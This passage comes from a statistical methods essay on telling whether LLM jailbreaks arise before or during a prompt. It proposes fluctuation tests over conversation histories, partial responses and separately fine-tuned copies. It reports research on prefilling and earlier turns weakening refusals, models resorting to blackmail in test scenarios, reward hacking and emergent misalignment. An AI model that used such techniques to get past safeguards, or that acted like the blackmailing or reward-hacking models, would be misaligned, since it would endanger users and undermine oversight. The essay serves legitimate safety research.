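Suppose the mean turns out to be one jailbreak per history. Every history might have a 1% rate, or one history in 40 might have a 40% rate while the rest have none. The means are the same but the variances are not:

| | Every history at 1% | One history in 40 at 40%, the rest at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean jailbreaks per history | 1 | 1 |
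| Variance from chance within histories | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Variance from differences between histories | 0 | 39 |
| Total variance | 0.99 | 39.6 |

The design effect in the second case is 40. An experimenter would hardly need a formal test to detect it. The susceptible history gives about 40 jailbreaks, while at a uniform 1% rate only about one history in 100,000 would give eight or more.

Finding a susceptible history is harder. If each history has a one-in-40 chance of becoming susceptible, 36% of experiments with 40 histories will contain no susceptible history and record no jailbreaks. Making more copies of each history does not help. An experiment needs 119 histories to have a 95% chance of including at least one that is susceptible.

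The design also needs Luria's control, in which 40 groups of 100 copies all come from a single history. The counts across these groups should be binomial. It also makes sense to send another set of copies the plain request, without the jailbreak message. If the model complies with it after one of the histories, the behaviour was already present in that conversation, and the jailbreak message did not reveal it.

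Unlike the cells in a bacterial culture, all 100 copies of a history inherit whatever happened in it, whether at the second turn or the twentieth, so the number of jailbreaks can't be used to infer when a change occurred. A design closer to the 1943 experiment would copy the conversation after every turn, so that one conversation becomes two and then four, with each copy continuing separately. Seven doublings give 128 copies. If some chance reply makes the rest of a conversation susceptible, a reply just after the first doubling affects 64 of the final copies, and one just after the last affects a single copy. By the arithmetic of Baake's model, the variance would be about 18 times the mean, provided that the susceptibility never fades and every susceptible copy gives a jailbreak. The experimenter would also have a full record of descent, which Luria lacked, and could trace a cluster of jailbreaks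 back to the turn they share.

### What a harmless history can do

Forty conversations on 40 subjects differ from each other much more than 40 tubes of broth do. If ordinary differences between harmless histories change how often a model complies, the counts will be overdispersed even if no rare event occurred.

There is good evidence that an earlier turn can change whether a model complies with a later request. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent nine commercial models the same final request after different first turns, using 60 requests with 10 repeats each. The requests were harmless and asked for opinions that models often decline to give, such as which institution of a given kind deserves a particular criticism. Asking one harmless factual question on the same topic first lowered compliance on all nine models, by between 3.7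 and 34.5 percentage points. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, compliance fell from 24.7% to 0.7%.

An earlier refusal made some models more likely to comply and others less likely. After the model refused an unrelated first request, compliance with the final request rose by 16.8 points on Anthropic's Opus 5 and fell by 30.5 points on Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) reports a similar experiment closer to the subject of jailbreaks, with 50 ambiguous cybersecurity requests and eight models. Compliance was 57.8% after an invented history of refusals and 81.0% after one of acceptances. In a control with 20 requests, even acceptances on unrelated tasks raised compliance from 42% to 68%.

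A "neutral" history has to exclude refusals and borderline requests, and harmless subject matter alone doesn't make histories comparable. The best remedy is probably to send the same user messages in every conversation and let only the model's sampled replies vary. Differences between histories then come from chance in the model's output, which is about as close as a conversation can get to random mutation in identical tubes of bacteria.

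The replies should also be the model's own. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a test scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. They added sentences meant to discourage blackmail to the models' written reasoning. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models or contexts had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The invented histories in *Same Request, Different Boundary* did change behaviour, but handwritten text may still give a poor estimate of how much natural histories vary.

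Existing work on risk across conversations measures something slightly different. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) treat a conversation as a random sequence of queries and estimate the probability that it leads to a catastrophic response. They built a set of 100 queries around each of 68 harmful goals, linked queries with similar meanings, and sampled 50 sequences for each way of choosing queries from the set. In cybercrime scenarios, with queries chosen at random and jailbreak text added to some, the typical 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1 ran from 72% to 94%. For Claude Sonnet 4 in chemical and biological scenarios, it ran from 0.1% to 10.6%, the interval that one catastrophic conversation in 50 would give.

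These intervals describe the average risk over a distribution of conversations. Each sampled sequence ran only once, so they cannot show how much the risk differs between sequences, which is the same weakness as taking one response per prompt. Rerunning each sequence 20 times would show it. The histories would still not be neutral, since Wang and colleagues chose the queries for their connection to the harmful goal. They also found that models were more likely to answer a harmful query when other questions surrounded it, even ones not directly related. Jordan found the opposite with a single harmless question, but the two studies used different models and very different requests. An experimenter therefore cannot assume whether a harmless history will make a model more or less likely to answer a harmful query.

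An automatic risk score might help screen out histories that are not really neutral. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence that scores conversations turn by turn. At the first turn of attack conversations, 86% of its scores fell in two middle bands, and by the fourth turn 92% were in the highest band. But at its lowest threshold the defence flagged nearly every harmless query, so a strict screen would throw away most of the usable histories.

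### The history is part of the prompt

A language model processes the history and the jailbreak message as one continuous text, so two histories followed by the same message are two different prompts. Prompts can differ in strength under any of the three hypotheses. Even if the experiment works perfectly and one history in 40 gives 40 jailbreaks, that result alone doesn't show that the jailbreak was latent in the model.

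The design improves on an ordinary comparison of prompts because the histories existed before anyone sent the jailbreak message, and nobody wrote them to weaken the model's refusals. High variance therefore shows that something before the message determined the model's susceptibility. This resembles hypothesis b1, but the susceptibility depends on the conversation history, so deleting the history removes it and leaves the weights unchanged.

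Low variance is even less informative about the weights, because all 40 histories share them. As with fresh calls, the counts could be binomial whether training left the model susceptible or the message caused the jailbreak on its own. Distinguishing these cases would require separately trained copies of the model.

Conversation history may also matter less often than the design requires. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports 15 attack conversations that could run for several rounds. Four produced jailbreaks, three of them in the first round, before there was any history to inherit. Four jailbreaks are far too few to estimate a general rate, but an experimenter should first check how often the jailbreak message works in a fresh conversation.

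### Branching a response part-way through

The second design moves the split point past the jailbreak message and into the response. The experimenter samples many responses to one prompt, stops each after t tokens, and then samples many continuations from each partial response. Each partial response is a unit, and its continuations are the trials. Repeating this for different values of t shows how much the first t tokens determine the outcome.

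Let J be 1 if the finished response is a jailbreak and 0 if not. Let q_t be the probability that J will be 1, given the prompt and the first t tokens of the response. Then q₀ is *p*, the overall jailbreak rate for the prompt, and q_t is 0 or 1 once the response is complete.

In between, q_t has to equal the average of the values it could take after the next token, weighted by how likely each token is:

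q_t = Σ P(next token = w) × q_{t+1}(w), summed over all tokens w

A quantity like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is a martingale. The result follows from basic probability and does not depend on how language models work inside. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, proves the underlying fact that the probabilities of all complete responses extending a partial response add up to the probability of the partial response. *Just on Time* (2026) uses the general version, that the probability of a fixed event is a martingale as the known context grows. *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies a different quantity, the accumulated gap between the tokens a model samples and the probabilities it gave them, so its variance formula does not apply to q_t.

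At any t, the variance of the final outcome splits into two parts:

*p*(1 − *p*) = Var(q_t) + E[q_t(1 − q_t)]

Var(q_t) is the variance between partial responses, and the other term is the chance variation that remains within them. Successive changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so Var(q_t) is the sum of the average squared changes in q up to token t. It starts at zero, never falls, and reaches *p*(1 − *p*) when every response is complete. Dividing it by *p*(1 − *p*) gives the intraclass correlation ρ for continuations that share their first t tokens. The design is thus a fluctuation test with a movable split point, and ρ rises from 0 to 1 as that point moves from the start of the response to the end.

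In the earlier case, one response in 100 opens with a sentence of agreement, and 90% of those go on to give the harmful content. The counts from fresh calls were binomial, so they didn't reveal the role of the opening. After the opening sentence, q is 0.9 for 1% of partial responses and 0 for the rest, so Var(q_t) is 0.0080 out of a final 0.0089, and ρ is 0.90. The jump in q at that sentence shows that most of the uncertainty about the outcome is resolved there. If q had instead risen in small steps over 200 tokens, no single point would have been decisive.

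Rarity is a problem here too, since there is only a 33% chance that any of 40 partial responses opens with agreement. One shortcut is to take a response already known to be a jailbreak and resample from successive points along it. This takes much less compute, but it selects on the outcome. Because q must rise from *p* to 1 along such a response, only the position and steepness of the rise are informative. The variance formula also no longer applies, because the chosen response is not a random draw.

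Even a perfect estimate of q_t shows only when the model commits within a response, and the model has processed the whole jailbreak prompt before it writes the first token. Two models could have identical curves under the jailbreak prompt, each with a jump at the fifth token, even if one already complied with the plain request 2% of the time and the other never did.

Macar and colleagues tested part of the prompt's role by giving a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. They picked 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. They then moved the first few sentences of that reasoning to a version of the question without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, repeating this with progressively longer extracts. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more of the reasoning, and the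 rise was usually gradual. This design separates the influence a prompt has already had on the text from its continuing influence while it is present, which branching under a single prompt cannot do.

### Experiments that resample from intermediate points

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) ran the first large experiment of this kind, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They took 30 questions from each of seven tasks and generated one response per question by always choosing the most likely token. At every position in the response, they listed the alternative tokens with at least a 5% probability and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then applied a statistical test for sudden changes in the distribution of final answers.

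The share of responses with at least one sudden change depended heavily on the task, ranging from none in a coin-flip puzzle to 63% in a task about joining the last letters of names. In one question about an actress, the correct name stayed the most likely answer until token 34, when the model wrote a different name and almost all the probability shifted to that name. Other changes occurred at trivial tokens, such as an opening bracket. The method used about a million tokens per response.

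Some of the variation in such data is sampling noise. If the true value of q is 0.5, an estimate from 30 continuations has a standard error of 0.09, and two neighbouring estimates will typically differ by 0.13 even if q has not changed. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise on two models with 8 billion parameters, using 100 multiple-choice questions, 200 continuations per branch and 1.77 billion tokens in total. With that many samples, the curves became smooth except at a few sharp forks, and the noise shrank almost exactly as expected for independent samples. The raw variance between partial responses therefore overstates Var(q_t) until the analyst subtracts the sampling variance.

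*Forking Fast* also reduces the number of samples needed by pooling neighbouring positions between forks. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, pooling helped about as much as collecting 3.3 times the data. However, it did slightly worse than the raw counts at the largest forks, where accuracy matters most in a search for a decisive event. Checking fewer positions also reduces accuracy around forks, where the error more than doubled when the gap between checks increased from four tokens to 16.

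The model's uncertainty about the next token is not a reliable substitute for sampling continuations. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) shows that at positions with high uncertainty, the model is often choosing between near-synonyms, and the choice has no effect on the final answer.

Other experiments branch at sentences in the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before answering. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) took ten hard mathematics problems that one such model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and sampled 100 continuations at each sentence of 20 solutions. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the final answer more than sentences that carried out calculations.

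Macar and colleagues applied the same approach to unsafe behaviour. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on the outcome, while sentences that formed the plan had a larger effect. A sentence that sounds like the cause of an unsafe act may therefore not be where the model committed to it, which is a good reason to locate the commitment by resampling rather than reading.

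### How early a refusal is decided

In the older chat models, the commitment to refuse or comply usually came at the start of the response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested two model families, Llama-2 and Gemma, on 330 harmful instructions. About 96% of the safety-trained models' responses opened with a stock refusal phrase. Safety training had changed the probabilities of the first few tokens far more than those of later ones. When the response was prefilled with the beginning of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the prefilled text got longer. Prefilling a refusal phrase reduced the rate of harmful responses from Llama-2 without safety training from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%.

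For models like these, q would be almost settled within a few tokens. Some researchers have used this to avoid sampling whole responses. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes an earlier shortcut that estimates the chance of refusal with little compute by adding up the probabilities of typical refusal openings at the first position. It would miscount responses that open politely and refuse later, or that open with a refusal and then comply.

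Newer training methods can extend the effect further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens. Between tokens 20 and 100, this measure averaged 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with training in stages of increasing difficulty. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal signals of harmfulness became clearer as a harmful response went on, so the information needed for a late refusal may be present even when the model does not act on it.

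The closest published match to the branched design comes from work on reasoning models. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five chains of thought for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, then five final answers from each chain. A judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The table gives the average standard deviation of those scores.

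| Model | Given only the prompt | Given the prompt and one chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought affects whether the model refuses. Part of the drop in these averages comes from sample size, because the left-hand figures use up to 25 answers and the right-hand ones only five, and smaller samples tend to have smaller standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome with a 10% rate, the average standard deviation would fall from about 0.28 to 0.17 even if the chain of thought made no difference.

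Individual prompts give much more convincing evidence. For one request about identity theft, two of the five chains led to full compliance in all ten continuations, and the other three led to refusal in all ten. A single compliance rate shared by all five chains could not plausibly produce that pattern. A fluctuation test would be expected to produce it when the decisive event occurs between the prompt and the final answer.

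To find where in the chain this happened, they selected prompts on which the chain clearly mattered and sampled ten continuations after each successive sentence. In the DeepSeek model based on Llama, the first sentence often settled the outcome. Two openings that differed only slightly in wording had average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety rules, the outcome settled more gradually. The models differ in size and training, so the contrast could have several causes.

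A model can commit to refusing or complying as late as the end of its reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) estimated from models' internal states how strongly they were inclined to refuse at each token. In reasoning models that did badly on safety tests, this inclination dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer, while well-aligned models showed little or no drop. An experimenter who branched only the opening sentences of such a model's reasoning could miss the point where it commits, though these internal scores are not measured refusal rates.

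## Designs that compare separately trained copies

Copies of a model that train separately end up with different weights, so they match Luria's cultures more closely than conversation histories do. To make them, a researcher starts many fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data. If the random choices differ between runs, the copies have a common ancestor but separate later histories.

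No one seems to have trained multiple copies of a model to trace a jailbreak, but researchers have trained them for other reasons, and their results give some idea of how much the copies differ and what can go wrong.

### Training as growth

The checkpoint corresponds to the founding cell, and training corresponds to growth without the virus. A finished copy keeps what it acquired in training, as a resistant cell keeps its mutation, and it answers every later prompt with the same weights.

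However, a copy's jailbreak count does not show when during training the change happened. Every trial inherits all of the copy's earlier training, just as trials that continue a conversation inherit its whole history, so the count reflects only how strong the propensity is at the end of training.

Checkpoints saved during training can show when a behavior appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used them to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They trained Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, with two random seeds, which are numbers that determine a run's random choices. The last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other.

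### Setting up the runs

A fluctuation test on trained copies could go as follows:

1. Choose a checkpoint from before the stage of training under suspicion, and test it with every prompt that the finished copies will receive.
2. Fine-tune 20 copies on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed or the order of the examples.
3. Send each copy the same set of jailbreak prompts, the same number of times and at the same temperature. Have one judge label all the responses.
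4. Count the jailbreaks for each copy.
5. As the equivalent of Luria's control, count the jailbreaks in 20 repeat tests of one copy.

The prompts can differ in strength, because every copy receives all of them.

The split point must again come before the suspected event. If someone suspects that safety training left a released model with a rare weakness, fine-tuning that model 20 times would only produce 20 copies that inherit it. The experimenter instead has to repeat the safety training 20 times from a checkpoint saved before it began. The released model is one culture of the many that the same recipe could have produced. Outsiders can rarely run this experiment because developers seldom publish both the earlier checkpoint and the safety data.

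Changing only the order of the training examples can produce different outcomes. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), the image models all started from the same pretrained weights, so data order was the only source of randomness. In the two set-ups that did best on unfamiliar images, one or two of the five seeds did much worse than the others on all three tests.

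The experimenter also needs to know whether fine-tuning of any kind would weaken refusals. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared each fine-tuned model with its starting model and, for 12 of their 13 datasets, with a control trained on the same prompts with harmless answers. A fluctuation test could use both comparisons. Their data cannot serve as a fluctuation test because they trained each of eight models only once on each dataset.

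### Why high variance tells more than low variance

If the counts vary much more between copies than in the control, some copies acquired the propensity before anyone sent a jailbreak prompt. All the copies received the same prompts, so the difference must come from training.

Uneven conditions threaten this conclusion less than they did in Luria and Delbrück's 1943 experiment, because whatever made the trained copies differ acted before the prompt and left its effect in the weights. The experimenter still has to rule out differences in measurement, such as running some copies at a different sampling temperature.

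High variance between copies is consistent with both latent behaviour and latent susceptibility, and plain requests to the affected copies can tell these apart. High variance does not prove that the harmful content came from training, because when a long prompt supplies most of the content, the copies might differ only in how well they follow long instructions.

Low variance between copies is ambiguous, as it was for fresh calls. Every copy may have inherited the trait, or the prompt may induce the jailbreak in all of them. With trained copies, fine-tuning may instead have taught the trait to every copy.

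Testing the ancestral checkpoint narrows this down and serves the same purpose as Luria's small inocula. Answering prompts doesn't change the weights, so an experimenter can test the checkpoint thousands of times and then train copies of it.

| Checkpoint's response to the jailbreak prompts | Finished copies | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreaks | High rates in a few copies, none in the rest | The propensity arose in those copies during fine-tuning |
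| No jailbreaks | Similar rates in all copies | Fine-tuning gave the propensity to every copy |
| Jailbreaks | Similar rates in all copies | The copies inherited the propensity, or the prompt induces the jailbreak in any copy |
| Jailbreaks | Similar rates in most copies, none in a few | A few copies lost the propensity during fine-tuning |

The third row stays ambiguous even after the test. If the checkpoint also complies with the plain request, the behaviour was latent. If it doesn't, distinguishing latent susceptibility from a prompt-induced jailbreak requires splitting the copies earlier in training.

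The checkpoint has to receive exactly the same prompts as the copies, including any system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then on up to about 43,000 examples of good behaviour. Misalignment on the standard questions fell as the number of good examples grew, but it persisted when a system prompt about coding came first. A tester who used only the standard questions could mistake such a model for a clean ancestor.

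### The risk of missing the affected copies

Suppose an experimenter trains 20 copies and runs 1,000 trials on each. Each copy has a one-in-20 chance of acquiring a 4% jailbreak rate during training, and otherwise its rate stays at zero. For comparison, suppose every copy has a rate of 0.2%, which gives the same mean.

| | Every copy at 0.2% | One-in-20 chance of 4%, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean jailbreaks per copy | 2 | 2 |
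| Variance from chance within copies | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Variance from differences between copies | 0 | 76 |
| Total variance | 2.0 | 77.9 |

The total of 78 is an average over many hypothetical experiments, and the result of a real one would depend on how many affected copies it included. If one copy is affected and gives 40 jailbreaks, the sample variance is 80. If two are affected and each gives 40, it is about 152. The chance that no copy is affected is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the experimenter would then record no jailbreaks in 20,000 trials.

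That result would at least not look like a uniform 0.2% rate, which would give about 40 jailbreaks. It would be worse if every copy also had a background rate of 0.2% from some other cause. If no copies in the experiment were affected, the counts would then be binomial, and the experimenter could easily conclude that nothing of interest had happened in training.

As with conversation histories, the remedy is to add more copies rather than run more trials on each. Testing 59 copies gives a 95% chance of including at least one affected copy. The experimenter could cut the trials to 100 per copy and still have only a 1.7% chance of seeing no jailbreaks from a copy with a 4% jailbreak rate. But training is usually more expensive than running trials, so the savings may not cover the cost of 39 more training runs.

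### How much trained copies differ

Large differences between copies are well documented for ordinary tasks. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports on 100 fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT, whose scores were similar on the standard test but varied widely on examples of a different kind.

A fluctuation test is most likely to work when the copies fall into separate groups, some with the trait and some without. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions, making 80 copies for each mixture.

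With 5% exam questions, most copies scored near zero because they never learned the answer format. With 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Statistical tests confirmed the split (p < 0.001). With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. A larger model with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level with 10%.

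The variance was therefore high only in a middle range, where training produced the ability in some copies but not others. Variance between copies may be low just because the training recipe produces the trait reliably, as frequent mutation did in Bunting's bacterial cultures. Resetting whole layers also adds more randomness than changing the seed of an ordinary fine-tuning run, so copies from ordinary runs may differ less often in whether they have the trait.

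Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, found that training runs split into two groups in a setting closer to current practice, though unrelated to jailbreaks. They trained a 35-billion-parameter web agent to correct its own recurring mistakes. The least stable correction was clicking a filter for remote jobs on a copy of a job site. Its success rate was near 0.09 in four of ten training runs and near 0.80 in the other six.

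Ten runs is a small sample for claiming that the results form two groups. A test for more than one peak gave p = 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold, although a comparison of statistical models favoured two groups. With only five runs, the peak test gave p = 0.38. In an earlier draft, Sahu and Pandey had claimed, based on a few failed attempts, that training could not fix this mistake at all. They withdrew that claim after repeating the runs.

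They also measured the sources of the variation by combining three separately collected training sets with eight seeds. For the job-site filter, the choice of training set explained 48% of the variance and the seed about 10%. By their figures, roughly another third came from differences between runs that neither the training set nor the seed explained. Retraining with an identical configuration gave a success rate of 0.05 one time and 0.86 the next. Retesting a finished copy gave the same result each time, so measurement did not cause these differences.

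When Sahu and Pandey drew their training sets from one batch instead of collecting fresh ones, the standard deviation fell from 0.36 to 0.18. None of 24 runs then had a success rate below 0.10, compared with three of ten before. An experimenter who follows the advice to keep the data identical might similarly miss a propensity that arises only with certain samples.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, so copies trained on different data may differ because of the data. Fresh random samples from one source are still acceptable if the only question is whether the propensity came before the prompt, since any difference they cause arises in training. To find out whether chance alone can produce the propensity, the experimenter has to keep the data the same.

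### Seeds and safety

Evidence on unsafe behaviour is thinner, mostly because researchers train few copies. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models with two seeds each, comparing copies trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three did with only one.

A result that is significant with one seed but not the other is weak evidence that the two copies really differed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between insecure and secure training was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other. Only the second gap was significant, but both copies moved in the same direction. Two copies are also too few to show whether outcomes fall into separate groups or spread evenly.

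Three seeds are little better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 4.25%, 1.75% and 2.75% for three copies at the same step of training on insecure code. The interval for the first is 0.25% to 11.75%, so all three could easily have the same true rate. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also uses three seeds but, as is common, reports only their mean, and a fluctuation test needs the rate for each seed.

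The closest data to jailbreaks come from Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They sent every copy 440 plain unsafe requests and measured how often it complied. The compliance rate varied most between seeds for Llama after four passes through one dataset, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82.

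If the 440 responses were independent trials with one shared rate, the rates measured for five copies would typically span about 0.05. The observed range of 0.09 is nearly twice that, but it is the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found. They also ran something like Luria's control, testing one fine-tuned copy five times at a temperature of 0.7, and concluded that a lucky or unlucky evaluation could change a researcher's interpretation.

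In these results, compliance rose well above the starting model's rate for every combination of model and dataset, which looks nothing like a jackpot. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened refusals generally, by an amount that depended on the seed. A rare jailbreak might follow a different pattern. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models trained from scratch with five seeds at each of several sizes. The models' predictions for rare tokens ended up further apart than they had been before training, while their predictions for common tokens agreed much better. This result concerns tokens rather than behaviours, but it makes it plausible that separately trained copies differ most in their rare behaviours.

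### Moving the split point to pretraining

When fine-tuned copies all behave alike, the trait may come from pretraining, the initial training on general text. An experimenter can check by pretraining several models and fine-tuning each one several times, so that copies split once before pretraining and again before fine-tuning.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, compared separately trained copies using small models and an artificial task. They pretrained 278 copies on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each copy to calculate angles between cities in the same part of the world, and tested it on angles that combined cities from different parts. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although all the copies had finished pretraining with nearly the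 same training error.

To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, they fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in accuracy. They had picked the seven models to cover the whole range of outcomes, which inflates that share. In a repeat with 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the pretraining seed explained 73.6% of the variance.

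Chance during pretraining largely determined how the seven models scored. The strongest scored between 0.34 and 0.45 across fine-tuning seeds, and the weakest between 0.05 and 0.10. Only the borderline models varied much, one of them from 0.09 to 0.31. A researcher who had only the strongest or the weakest model would see little variation between fine-tuned copies and might wrongly think that chance in training played no part.

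Yang and Park could also estimate when the difference arose. They fine-tuned 266 of the models from an earlier checkpoint, where each had first reached the same level of error, and the results correlated at 0.84 with those from the end of pretraining, so most of the ranking was already in place. When they paired the starting weights of ten models with each other's data orders, a model's success did not carry over with either its weights or its data order. The difference therefore seems to have depended on the combination of the two, rather than on a single cause like a mutation.

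Repeating this for jailbreaks would be very expensive with a large model. The public Pythia models, which Fehlauer and colleagues used, come in ten separately pretrained versions at each of several sizes up to 410 million parameters. An experimenter could give each version the same safety training. However, models this small may be too weak for the results to carry over to larger ones.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

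Another approach takes less compute because it needs only two pretrained models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied where language models get cognitive biases, such as changing a decision when the wording changes but the facts do not. They used OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose usual instruction data (examples of how to respond to requests) led to different patterns of bias. They fine-tuned each model on its own data and on the other's, with three seeds per combination, and measured 32 biases in every copy. They call swapping the data in this way "cross-tuning".

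Copies that share the source of the biases, whether that is the pretrained model or the instruction data, should resemble each other. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the copies each way and compared the groupings with a silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014.

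Pretraining therefore mattered more, although 0.104 is still a low score and the groups overlapped considerably. The two models also differ in architecture and size, so "pretraining" here covers everything about the starting model. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern. For some biases, copies trained with certain seeds scored near zero while others scored much higher, but averages over the three seeds were more stable.

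The same swap could help with a jailbreak that appears at similar rates in every fine-tuned copy. If two developers' models responded differently to the same prompt, a researcher could exchange their safety data. If the jailbreak stayed with the pretrained model, it would have originated before safety training. If it moved with the data, safety training would be the likelier source. If it appeared in all four combinations of pretrained model and safety data, the result would fit a prompt that works on almost any model, or a weakness that both pretrained models share.

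### What the starting model can predict

A checkpoint that never misbehaves may still have features that make later misbehaviour more likely. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in models before fine-tuning them on narrow harmful data. They recorded each model's activations (the internal values it computes while reading a prompt) for 320 questions about harmful subjects and 1,414 ordinary ones. After fine-tuning, they scored at least 50 responses to each question.

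Activations from before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in the later scores on held-out questions. The scores also correlated with those of the original pretrained model, at about 0.3 on average. So the starting model partly determined where the misalignment appeared, but Zhang and colleagues point out that different training data produced different patterns from the same starting model.

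They predict which questions a model will answer badly, whereas a fluctuation test is about which copies will become unsafe. Yang and Park had some success with the second kind of prediction. They took a simple measurement of each pretrained model before fine-tuning, and the top tenth of models by that measurement included seven of the 15 best, far more than expected by chance but fewer than half.

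The starting model's behaviour can also be a poor guide to what further training will produce. *SimHack* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. The starting model's rate of hacking did not determine when the habit took hold, and repeated runs of the same recipe could differ. If a test of the checkpoint doesn't find the behaviour, this therefore shows that it was rare or absent when the copies split, but doesn't rule out a predisposition that further training can bring out.

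A test of the checkpoint needs enough trials, just as a baseline rate does. In the job-site task, Sahu and Pandey's untrained agent made the correct click in 1.4% of samples, and training raised this to a high rate in some runs but not in others. If samples were independent, a test of 20 would find no correct clicks about three times out of four. The experimenter would then conclude that the behaviour arose during training, when training had only made an existing behaviour more common.

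## Finding and removing dependence between trials

The last calculation and the binomial variance used as the baseline in a fluctuation test both assume independent samples. But trials are often correlated for reasons unrelated to when a jailbreak arose. Jailbreaks cluster when trials share a prompt template, a cached response or a judge's mistake, so almost any positive dependence can look like the inherited clusters of a trait that existed before the prompt.

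Dependence can also have the opposite effect. For units set up in the same way, the expected variance between their counts is

variance of one unit's count − covariance between two units' counts

A cause that acts on one unit at a time raises the first term and inflates the variance. If a cause instead makes different units behave alike, it raises the covariance and can hide variance.

### What correlated trials are worth

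Suppose an experimenter sends each of ten prompts 100 times, and the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would estimate the mean rate equally well. Here, 1,000 trials give an effective sample size of about 168. If the measured jailbreak rate is 10%, the 95% interval is about ±1.9 percentage points when the experimenter ignores the correlation and about ±4.5 when they account for it.

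Adding more trials per prompt barely helps, because with K prompts the effective sample size cannot exceed K/ρ, which is 200 here. Spreading the same 1,000 trials over a hundred prompts, with ten trials each, gives a design effect of 1.45 and an effective sample size of about 690.

A ρ of 0.05 may be modest. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models ten differently worded prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle, sampled each model-prompt pair 100 times, and divided the variance in the responses between its sources.

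| Measure | Prompt | Model | Particular pairing of model and prompt | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality of the ideas | 36.43% | 40.94% | 12.07% | 10.56% |
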